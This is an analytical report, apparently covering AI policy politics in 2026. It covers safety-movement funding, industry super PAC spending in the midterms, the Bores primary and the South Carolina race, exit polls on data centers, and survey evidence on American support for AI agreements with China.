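Skeptics can point out that the same names keep recurring. The Future of Life Institute held the New Orleans meeting, published the declaration and organized the September assembly, and one of its staff signed the May letter. Steinhauser suggested Kremer to the Center for AI Safety, signed her letter and leads the alliance whose ideas reached Grayston's church. PauseAI, which wants to halt AI development and has some funding from effective altruists, started a branch in Boise, Idaho, through a rock musician angry that AI companies had used copyrighted songs. In spring 2026 the branch had 10 volunteers and 500 petition signatures.

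Some of the people making this case have interests of their own. Schachtel also advises Innovation Council Action, a pro-industry group, and Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of an industry super PAC. Their evidence about the loan and the founders is still accurate. The safety movement did pay for the organization, but the anger the organization wanted to use may still have been real.

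The circle of national organizers seems to be small, and it would probably be much smaller without the safety groups' money and contacts. Local opposition is larger and depends much less on those groups. By November 2025, according to Semafor, candidates from both parties had already won votes in local races by promising to limit AI's growth. Humans First was not incorporated until two months later.

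## Industry leaders, their warnings and their election spending

Some leaders of AI companies have asked for limits on their own technology, while others have spent heavily to block strict legal limits. Two rival political networks, both funded mostly by technology money, spent at least $117 million combined on the 2026 elections. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, many after campaigning against data centers and technology billionaires. The economy and Trump's unpopularity probably explain much more of that result than AI does. Ballot measures on data centers gave clearer evidence of cross-party agreement, because voters chose restrictions in 40 of 41 cases.

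### The executives who ask for limits

AI employees called for limits in a July 2026 letter, and the heads of some companies made their own appeals in September. In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they move, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these whatever others did. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

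If an executive stops making a product he thinks is dangerous while competitors carry on, his company loses customers and staff to them, and the dangerous systems arrive about as soon as they would have anyway. Every company might prefer a general slowdown and still keep going, because none can count on the others to slow down. A rule that binds all of them solves that problem. The companies can't easily arrange a slowdown in private, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. Executives also see new models before the public does, so their alarm may reflect something outsiders don't yet know.

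Some of the same people have made political donations that run counter to their warnings. Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit (2026). He spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026), although Trump had dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $50 million, mostly for Republican campaigns. Donors have many reasons to support a party, so these donations don't prove that anyone's warning was insincere. But suspicious voters can cite them, and conservatives in Engagious' focus groups were already unmoved by executives' warnings.

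### The case against new rules

Someone can agree that advanced AI is dangerous and still think a slowdown would make things worse. An American law slows only the companies it covers. If a Chinese developer overtook them, the most capable systems would come from companies outside American law, and the United States would have less to offer China in a negotiation. On this view, a long lead is a safeguard because a company that is a year ahead can spend part of that year fixing problems.

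Delay also harms people. If AI helps researchers find a cancer drug, patients it would have saved will die if it arrives a year later, though nobody will ever know who they were. Rules written early can also become outdated. Congress might require a test that suits today's models and keep it long after the main danger has changed.

The two sides disagree mostly about what governments and companies can coordinate. Amodei includes international cooperation because he isn't proposing that the United States stop alone. The China objection would be a strong reason not to slow down much if Washington and Beijing couldn't check each other's conduct, but it would be much weaker if they could. It hardly applies to outside evaluators, who would delay the companies only slightly.

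Competition with China seems to have been a disappointing campaign message for Republicans. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". She was talking about an election in which voters mostly heard about AI through data centers. Politico's poll earlier in the year found MAGA voters evenly split on putting safety first once the question mentioned China, so the argument may still work when the subject is advanced models rather than local data centers.

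### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over the rules meant to restrain it that they serve the industry instead. Critics of the AI companies say that the largest firms want expensive rules because they can afford them and smaller rivals can't. If a compulsory audit cost $5 million for each new model, a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.025% of it on an audit, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. These critics could cite Altman's testimony to a Senate committee in May 2023, when he suggested that the government license the most powerful models.

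People who want less AI regulation and people who want more both accuse AI companies of seeking rules that serve their own interests. David Sacks, who accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators, wants fewer rules. Steve Bannon accuses the big companies of seeking rules that would shut out competitors, but he wants the government to approve powerful models before release. He presumably objects to the companies' influence over the rules, so a strict law that they had opposed might satisfy him.

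One reply is that lawmakers can exempt small companies. In answering Sacks, Amodei cited a California law, supported by Anthropic, that exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its main requirements. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold would also exempt smaller developers. A fixed computing threshold protects small companies less over time, because computing gets cheaper and more developers exceed it.

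The industry's own behavior is also hard to reconcile with the charge that strict rules protect the largest companies, because not all of those companies want them. Meta set up super PACs to fight strict state rules, as Urwin described in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, and Brockman helped finance another. The investor Marc Andreessen's opposition is weaker evidence, since his firm invests in start-ups that such rules might hurt.

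A self-interested company can still support a good law, as Idaho's bail insurers did when they backed openness about court software. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to check closely how a bill would affect small competitors. It is also a reason to check the bills that opponents of strict rules want, because a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would be very valuable to the companies that helped write it.

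### The voluntary accord of September 29

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed the White House accord, though they disagreed about whether AI needed slowing down. Each is to hire its own outside auditor, as listed companies do for their accounts, but the law specifies what financial auditors must check and punishes them for lying. No such law backs the accord, so a company could ignore an inconvenient audit and risk only embarrassment.

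It suited the administration and the tech right because Trump could show he was dealing with the danger without binding the companies. It gave the populist right much less than the government approval that Bannon and his allies had asked for in May, since companies still decide whether to release a model. Companies also have a say in the minimum standards, the arrangement that people worried about regulatory capture object to most.

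Democrats such as Maria Cantwell and Lori Trahan kept asking for audits with legal force. The accord may still have helped their case, because companies that have agreed to hire auditors can't easily tell Congress that audits are impractical.

### How the companies took on partisan color

Republicans and Democrats used to rate the leading AI companies about equally, but their views have diverged, according to the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of the most visible brands in America. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's score was one percentage point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also scored higher among Republicans. Anthropic, new to the ranking, had a partisan gap of only one point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

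John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that all the AI companies except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". A Republican administration's praise for the industry could explain this, either by warming Republicans to the companies or by putting Democrats off, but the partisan gaps don't show which happened. In the same poll, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, so The Washington Times exaggerated when it wrote that Democrats had almost no favorable view of AI companies.

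The small gap between Republicans' and Democrats' views of Anthropic is surprising. Earlier in 2026, Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute could have widened the gap by driving Republicans away or winning over Democrats, but perhaps few respondents had heard of it. If the gap stays small, Anthropic will be one of the few AI companies that both parties might listen to.

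The trend is inconvenient for the populist right because Bannon treats the companies as enemies of Trump's voters, while Republicans as a whole now view most of the companies more favorably than Democrats do. A candidate who attacks OpenAI can expect a better response from Democrats than from Republicans.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman were among the founders of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First to support candidates who want stronger rules. Anthropic announced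 a $20 million donation to it, Urwin reported. Each network has a Republican arm and a Democratic arm.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | NDTV Profit |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 | NDTV Profit |
| Share who won | 85% | 59% | Calculated from the row above |
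| Spending on the Bores primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him | Stan |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time of that count. The spending totals are also uncertain. Public First supplied its own figure, and the writer Molly White's tracker counted $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs on House and Senate races, well below the two networks' combined total. Part of the difference may be spending on races for other offices, such as the $2 million Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds' campaign for governor of Florida.

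Crypto companies spent more than either network. Their main super PAC group, Fairshake, spent $166 million, and Leading the Future copied its method of supporting friendly candidates in both parties.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a state legislator from Manhattan, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of advanced AI. In June he lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress, after the two networks spent about $23 million on the race. Leading the Future could use his defeat to warn other legislators against writing similarly strict AI laws.

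But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan pointed out, so Leading the Future defeated one of its critics without gaining an ally. The losing side outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, so the race doesn't show that large sums decide primaries.

Leading the Future then lost donors because of the victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. The investor Ron Conway, the only Democrat the group had named among its funders, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. A new group, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June to oppose the industry's super PACs. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, though it had once announced commitments of $140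 million.

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's 85 percent win rate is much higher than Public First's 59 percent, but most of the difference could come from the choice of races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and eight more who are in even races. It should expect about 43 of the 48 to win, or 89 percent, even if its money changes no votes.

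White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that 82 percent of the candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, a group linked to the exchange Coinbase, already had at least a 75 percent chance of winning. A fairer measure of such groups' influence would compare the results with forecasts made before the groups spent money, or leave out safe seats.

White took the second approach. The side that crypto and AI super PACs supported lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a result by the next morning. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Those figures are little evidence about AI spending, because more than $64 million of the losing money came from crypto groups trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in the Ohio Senate race. By White's figures for each race, AI groups spent only about $7 million of the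 losing money, including $960,000 from Public First, which wants the opposite of what Leading the Future wants.

The candidates' party also affected the networks' win rates. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost, according to a Fortune count that Stan cites. A network that supported more Republicans in close races would have had a lower win rate in 2026, whatever it said about AI.

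Donors who want access to members of Congress can still benefit from funding candidates in safe seats. Blocking a bill takes much less support than passing one, and a grateful committee member can quietly weaken a bill. But donors can't count on that gratitude. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, said after winning that AI needed "federal guardrails". Donalds publicly supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

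Public First's winning candidates include people who know AI regulation well. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who led the writing of AI laws in Colorado and California respectively, will enter the House. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom the network also supported, has proposed a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Because the network wants AI laws passed, electing a few members like these may matter more than its win rate.

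### The South Carolina Senate race

In South Carolina, AI money went into a competitive race. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent an estimated $4.1 million to $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" and campaigned for more protection for children online.

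Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you", but the race shows only that several million dollars didn't save a struggling candidate. Republicans also lost Senate races in Iowa, Texas, Maine and Kansas. White found only $81,000 of AI spending in Kansas, so a Republican could lose a conservative state even with little AI super PAC money in the race. The nickname may have hurt Graham, but no published evidence separates its effect from that of a bad year for her party.

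### What voters said in the exit poll

ABC, CBS, CNN, NBC, the Associated Press and Fox News arranged to share a single survey in 2026, the Voter Poll by the research firm SSRS, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States elections*. Similar findings from two of these networks therefore aren't independent confirmation. About 79,500 people answered the survey's question about party, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026).

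In NBC's report of the results, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. Most of the opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed local data centers but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

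Voters can easily call almost any issue "a major factor." CBS News (2026) reported that about nine in ten said this of government corruption, and about as many said it of the cost of living. When voters were asked in the exit poll for the most important issue facing the country, 39 percent chose the economy and 33 percent the state of democracy. AI wasn't among the six options, which the Romanian newspaper Adevărul lists in *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), so the poll can't show how many people would have put AI first.

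Other polls disagree about which party gained from the issue. A Hart Research survey for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that an earlier New York Times/Siena poll, in September, found slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. Opinion may have changed in between, but the questions also differed, and a voter could prefer Democrats on data centers and Republicans on keeping up with China.

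### Whether AI moved votes

The best evidence that opposition to data centers helped Democrats in the midterms comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among people who opposed local data centers, 48 percent planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 percent for a Republican. Opponents were more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

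The headline claims more than the survey shows. The survey questioned people once, before the election, so it can't show which opinion came first. An independent who was already angry with Trump may have turned against data centers because he promoted them. The researchers say only that the industry's unpopularity "may have contributed" to the Republican defeat.

Trump's unpopularity is a simpler explanation. In the exit poll, 63 percent of voters disapproved of his performance and 75 percent thought the economy was doing badly. CBS News (2026) concluded that the economic issues that helped him win in 2024 hurt his party two years later. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms even when the president is more popular than Trump was.

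Only 6 percent of Republicans voted for a Democrat for the House, compared with about 5 percent in 2024, according to The National Memo's *Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave'* (2026). Even among Republicans who did not call themselves MAGA, at least 84 percent voted Republican. More 2024 Republican voters than 2024 Democratic voters stayed home. Some of those Republicans may have been angry about data centers, but exit polls cover only people who voted.

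Democrats who campaigned on AI most likely won mainly because of a Democratic wave, with the issue adding some votes where they emphasized it. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governor's race in Texas, both made data centers central to their campaigns. Brown won by only about five points, so a small effect could have mattered there. To measure it, a researcher could compare Democrats who campaigned on data centers with Democrats in similar places who didn't, and see which group gained more since the previous election.

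The ballot measures give better evidence of how voters see the issue, because a Republican could vote against data centers without voting for a Democrat. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures, including a ban on building data centers in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. Residents probably proposed these measures where opposition was already strong, so the count overstates support nationwide. Nobody voted on rules for advanced models, so the results are not direct evidence of support for such rules.

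### What the result does to cross-party prospects

Candidates of both parties had noticed the public mood. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts about data centers, which went from mostly positive in 2024 to clearly negative in 2026. Republicans were more negative than Democrats. In Pennsylvania, a Republican accused the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, of being too friendly to technology companies, and Shapiro then restricted data centers.

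Mike Rogers in Michigan and Jon Husted in Ohio, Republicans who had departed from Trump's line on data centers, both lost. A Republican deciding whether to support a Democratic AI bill in 2027 can't cite either of them as proof that voters reward independence from Trump on AI. The Republicans who remain in Congress mostly hold safer seats, where they have more to fear from a primary than from a general election. A quarter of all voters in the exit poll called themselves MAGA, and most MAGA Republicans said they were voting to support Trump.

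Democrats also have a reason to keep the issue for themselves. Attacking companies that Democrats dislike and Republicans increasingly approve of will please Democratic voters, but it may also make it harder for a Republican senator to join in. Representative Greg Casar called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would need new forests for all the subpoenas.

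The losing side is still strong in the Senate, where Democrats can't pass most bills alone. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded supporters of regulation about this and told them to "focus on a broad coalition for action".

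## What voters say about AI agreements with other countries

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about regulating AI at home but very few about AI agreements with other governments. Most Republican voters said they would welcome a deal with China when pollsters described Trump negotiating it and China making the concessions. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules in an experiment that presented the choice more plainly. No published poll appears to give results by party on a deal that would put equal limits on American and Chinese companies and let inspectors check both.

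### The May 2026 question about Trump and China

In a May 2026 survey, ARI asked Republican voters whether they would support Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China. Seventy-seven percent said they would, 47 percent strongly and 30 percent somewhat. Nine percent were opposed and 14 percent were not sure.

The wording made the agreement easy to like. Respondents read that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules", and that the rules would make sure "America, not China, sets the global standard". They also read that the agreement would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that it would never let AI control nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone objects to those aims, and the nuclear pledge would add little to what Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in 2024.

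Trump's name probably raised support. In Barber and Pope's experiment, his backing for a liberal position raised Republican support by the equivalent of 11 to 16 percentage points. If his name had the same effect in ARI's poll, support without it would be between 61 and 66 percent. This is only a rough estimate, because ARI did not ask a version of the question without his name.

The word "force" matters more, because a president who can force China to accept American rules doesn't have to offer anything in return. Respondents therefore had no concessions to weigh, and a voter who would reject any limit on an American company could still answer "strongly support". The promise about the global standard would also appeal to people who mainly want to win the AI race, since it presents the agreement as a victory. Respondents read nothing about foreign inspectors, limits on American chips or what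 would happen if China cheated.

The 77 percent is also similar to the support for other proposals in the survey. Almost as many respondents supported Trump's plan for government tests of advanced AI, and 85 percent supported independent audits, in a question that mentioned neither Trump nor China. Some respondents may simply have agreed with most of what the pollster proposed.

The answers show that few Republican voters object to negotiating with China about AI. Voters who considered any deal with Beijing a betrayal could have opposed this one, but only 9 percent of Republicans did. So Trump would probably risk little with his own voters by opening talks, if he could present the result as a win.

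These results don't show support for a reciprocal agreement, in which both countries accept the same limits. Most of the conservative men in Engagious' dial tests favored a binding international agreement, but a few focus groups can't show how common that view is. A pollster could tell half of a sample that China would accept American rules and the other half that both countries would accept the same rules. The difference between the two halves would measure how much reciprocity reduces support.

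### An experiment on national and international rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used more neutral wording. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare.

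The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or "agreed internationally by many countries".

The main measure was the marginal mean, which is the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose. If respondents chose 540 of 1,000 proposals for international rules and 460 of 1,000 for national rules, the marginal means would be 54 and 46 percent, an eight-point advantage for international rules. Respondents had to choose one proposal from each pair, so a marginal mean of 50 percent means the feature made no difference on average. Because the other features varied at random, the advantage can't come from international proposals being, say, safer.

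The table shows the advantages that Lundgren and Tallberg found in each country, in percentage points.

| Country | International over national rules | Safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +7.0 | +14.2 |
| India | +5.4 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| Brazil | +4.6 | +9.3 |
| Germany | +4.2 | +21.0 |
| Britain | +3.4 | +22.2 |
| United States | +0.4 (could be chance) | +16.8 |
| China | −4.0 | +1.3 (could be chance) |

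Respondents in five countries preferred international rules, while those in China preferred national ones. Even the clear preferences were mild. When one proposal in a pair had national rules and the other had international rules, respondents across the seven countries picked the international one roughly 53 percent of the time. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same kind of rules, so that feature couldn't affect the choice.

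The margin of error for the United States runs from about −1 to +2 points, so Americans on average had no strong preference either way. They cared far more about whether the rules would keep people safe. Campaigners might therefore do better to talk about what an agreement would prevent than to praise international cooperation.

But an average effect near zero can hide two opposed groups. If half of Americans chose international proposals 55 percent of the time and the other half 45 percent, the marginal mean would still be 50. Lundgren and Tallberg did not divide Americans by party, so their result can't show whether Republicans and Democrats lean in opposite directions.

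The study compared people on the left and right across all seven countries and found that ideology made little difference to any of the choices. It measured ideology with economic questions about income equality, public ownership of business and whether governments should provide for people. A nationalist who distrusts both big business and foreign governments could score anywhere on these questions.

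Attitudes to sovereignty mattered more. Before the experiment, respondents said whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international AI rules to national ones, while those who disagreed had almost no preference. If American nationalists are similar, many of them could be open to persuasion, but the finding combines people from all seven countries.

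International rules had their largest advantage in warfare, at 5 points, compared with about 2 points in the workplace and in policing. One country's weapons threaten its neighbors more than its hiring software does, which may explain the difference. Even on warfare, Americans had no significant preference and Chinese respondents strongly favored national rules.

Chinese respondents may support an agreement despite disliking international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that a proposal combining safety, government authority and international rules would win about 60 percent of its comparisons in the United States and 54 percent in China. Chinese respondents liked government authority more than they disliked international rules. However, people in an authoritarian country may be careful about what they tell a pollster, and the government can ignore their answers.

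The experiment is limited evidence about a deal with China, because Americans who read about rules agreed "by many countries" may have thought of Britain and Germany. More than four in ten American respondents also failed a test of whether they were reading carefully, although the results barely changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left out everyone who failed.

### A treaty banning autonomous weapons

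The best evidence that Republicans would accept a binding agreement is about lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. In the University of Maryland's survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, 74 percent wanted the United States to work toward a treaty banning their development, with an international agency to enforce the ban. Support was 75 percent among Republicans, 77 percent among Democrats, and 71 percent in the most heavily Republican states.

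Respondents to this survey first read a briefing on the proposed treaty. They then read the strongest arguments for and against it and rated how convincing each one was before saying whether they favored the treaty. Experts from both sides of the debate had checked the material for accuracy and balance. The results therefore estimate what people would think after hearing both sides, which may be quite different from the current opinions that an ordinary poll measures.

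Between 60 and 64 percent of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing. One was that enemies that used the weapons could gain the upper hand if the United States restrained itself and its allies. Another was that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian casualties. The arguments for the treaty, such as the danger of the weapons getting out of control, convinced 74 to 81 percent. Many people must have found both sides convincing and still supported the ban, so an opponent who brings up cheating enemies would be repeating an argument they had already considered.

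This treaty includes terms that were not in ARI's question. It would bind the United States as well as its rivals and give power to an international body, which one might expect nationalists to resent.

A ban on developing machines that kill without human control is unusually easy to support, because it would not take away a product that voters use or slow a company whose shares they own. Respondents were also not told that Trump opposed the treaty, and his opposition might well open a gap between the parties. Overall support had fallen from 81 percent in March 2024, by more than the 2025 survey's three-point margin of error, and that survey is now more than a year old.

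### Limits on superhuman AI

Few polls give party figures for a ban on superintelligence, and the clearest dates from before mid-2024. TIME reported that in this poll, by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 80 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats wanted American policy to prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities. The institute campaigns for caution on AI. The word "quickly" also let people agree without supporting a permanent ban.

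In June 2024 it asked 1,040 Americans how the United States should use its lead in AI. Fifty percent wanted the country to prevent anyone from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and demanding tests. Twenty-three percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The more popular option relies on American power, much like the agreement in ARI's question, and doesn't mention a treaty. It drew less support than ARI's agreement, perhaps because respondents had an alternative and the sample included Democrats and independents.

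None of these questions covers Bernie Sanders's proposal that Washington and Beijing stop AI development together. The closest recent question with figures for both Harris and Trump voters is Politico's from September 2026 on pausing AI development, which Harris voters supported more than Trump voters did. But someone who supports a pause may be thinking only of American companies, or may assume that everyone would stop.

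### Whether voters expect China to comply

In an early poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. Only 4 percent of Americans trusted it a great deal. The poll was taken after the White House published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in 2022. Naming the Communist Party instead of China may have increased the distrust, but the distrust is too high for wording to explain most of it.

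A person who expects China to cheat might conclude that an agreement would be pointless, or that it would need strict inspections. The poll had no question about inspections, so it can't show how many of those distrustful Republicans would accept an agreement that included them. The results do suggest that a promise from Beijing alone would convince few voters in either party.

In the same poll, answers about AI at home changed when the subject of China came up. At first, 66 percent of respondents preferred policies that would limit rapid AI development, with almost no difference between the parties, and 19 percent preferred rapid development. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50 percent preferred limits and 33 percent preferred rapid development. Since the same people answered twice, some may have changed their answer because they could tell where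 the questions were leading.

No recent poll appears to repeat the question about compliance, but Americans have become less hostile to China. In Kafura (2026), *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs reported that Americans' rating of China rose from 26 in 2024 to 39, on a scale from 0 (very negative feelings) to 100 (very positive). Among Republicans, it rose from 20 to 31.

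People can feel warmer toward a country and still not trust it to keep a secret promise. In summer 2026, 81 percent of Americans were concerned about the Chinese government's ability to spy on them, and 79 percent were concerned about technology theft and unfair trade (Reagan Institute, 2026). Voters with those worries would probably want to know how anyone would catch China breaking an AI agreement.

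### How much leading the AI race matters

Republicans care more than Democrats about the United States leading in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called it extremely or very important for the country to be the world's leader in developing AI. The gap by age was larger, with 56 percent of people aged 65 and over and 26 percent of those under 30 giving that answer. Older voters were also more willing than younger ones to put speed before caution in December 2025, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

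Few people in either party think the United States is ahead of China in AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 17 percent of Republicans said the United States was more advanced, 30 percent said China was, 20 percent said the two were level and 33 percent were not sure. Among Democrats, 9 percent put the United States ahead and 43 percent put China ahead.

These beliefs affect how voters see an agreement. A voter who thinks America leads may see a freeze on both sides as giving up an advantage. A voter who thinks China leads might welcome the same freeze because it would hold China back, or might want America to catch up first. Pew's survey doesn't show which reaction is more common. But when campaigners say an agreement would preserve America's lead, many of the voters they address won't believe America has one.

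Leading in AI is also a lower priority than safety. In the September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China, the Los Angeles Times reported. Respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them.

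Polls that make people choose between restraining AI and keeping the US lead have had mixed results. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, in which a majority wanted stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Americans in Politico's September poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, although 63 percent thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead.

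In all these questions, the United States slows down while China does not. An agreement is meant to avoid that situation, so voters who refuse to let China get ahead might still accept limits on both countries if they expected China to comply. Voters who are sure that Beijing would cheat would see a mutual limit as America slowing down alone, so their answers to these questions are probably a fair guide to how they would react to an agreement.

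### What Republicans think of foreign commitments

Most of Trump's core supporters favor an active American role abroad, at least while he is president. *Results from the Reagan Institute Summer Survey* (Shaw, Anderson and Classen, 2026) reports on interviews with 1,555 adults in May and June 2026. Seventy-six percent of MAGA Republicans thought the United States should "be more engaged and take the lead" in international events, compared with 60 percent of other Republicans and 55 percent of Democrats.

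The phrase "take the lead" describes foreign policy in flattering terms and doesn't imply accepting limits set with other countries. Nearly two thirds of all respondents also agreed that the country would be better off withdrawing from international affairs and focusing on problems at home, and MAGA and other Republicans differed little on this. Many people must have agreed with both statements, so neither reliably predicts how they would judge a particular treaty.

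Support for engagement also seems to depend on who is president. The Reagan Institute found that 46 percent of each party favored it in 2021, when Biden took office. By 2025 support had risen to 69 percent among Republicans and 65 percent among Democrats, so Trump's return can't be the only reason for the increase. Over the next year, support rose to 71 percent among Republicans but fell by ten points among Democrats.

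MAGA Republicans are less open to cooperation when the question is about China. Kafura reports that in the Chicago Council's July survey, 63 percent of them wanted to limit the growth of China's power, while 57 percent of other Republicans and large majorities of Democrats preferred friendly cooperation and engagement. An advocate could still describe an AI agreement to MAGA voters as a limit on China's power, which would be accurate if the agreement restricted what Chinese companies could build.

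MAGA Republicans' views of NATO, the military alliance with Canada and much of Europe, show that people can dislike an institution and still support its obligations. In the Reagan Institute's survey, 63 percent of them would support leaving NATO. Yet 69 percent, after reading about the alliance's promise of collective defense, said the United States should respond with military force if an ally were attacked. Respondents who wanted to leave were most receptive to arguments about American interests. Sixty-eight percent of them said they would be more likely to support membership because allies control most Arctic territory, and the same share said so because allies give the country greater access to military manufacturing. These answers are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, but they do suggest which arguments are worth testing for an AI agreement.

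The Reagan Institute also asked about a deal in which the United States would ease restrictions on selling China advanced technology with possible military uses, in exchange for rare earth minerals and larger Chinese purchases of American farm products. Shaw and colleagues reported that 61 percent of Republicans supported this, as did 61 percent of MAGA Republicans, but only 39 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of independents. Republicans in Congress, however, have been working to keep advanced chips out of China.

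Republican voters, then, will accept a concession to China in some circumstances. Pollsters asked the question weeks after Trump met Xi in Beijing, and about 60 percent of MAGA supporters thought his approach to China was about right, so many may have assumed the deal was his. The deal would also loosen controls on American companies and bring farmers money, while an AI treaty would tighten controls and offer no visible payment.

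Democrats favor cooperation with China in general, but most did not support this trade. They may have objected to selling technology with military uses, or to a deal they associated with Trump. If they objected mainly to the association with Trump, putting his name on an AI agreement could gain Republican support but lose some Democrats who would otherwise have backed it.

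## How leaders have won support for arms control from sceptical voters

American presidents known for toughness have usually won support for arms agreements more easily than presidents known for wanting peace. Political scientists call this the hawk's advantage. In one experiment, a conciliatory gesture toward China raised disapproval of a dovish president about three times as much as disapproval of a hawkish one. Dovish presidents have also got treaties through the Senate, sometimes by promising to spend more on weapons the treaties did not cover.

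### Why a hawk's support is more convincing

*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) defines hawks as leaders who favor confrontation with other countries, and doves as those who favor cooperation and compromise. The usual example of a hawk making peace is Richard Nixon, a fervent anti-communist who visited Communist China in 1972 and gained support at home.

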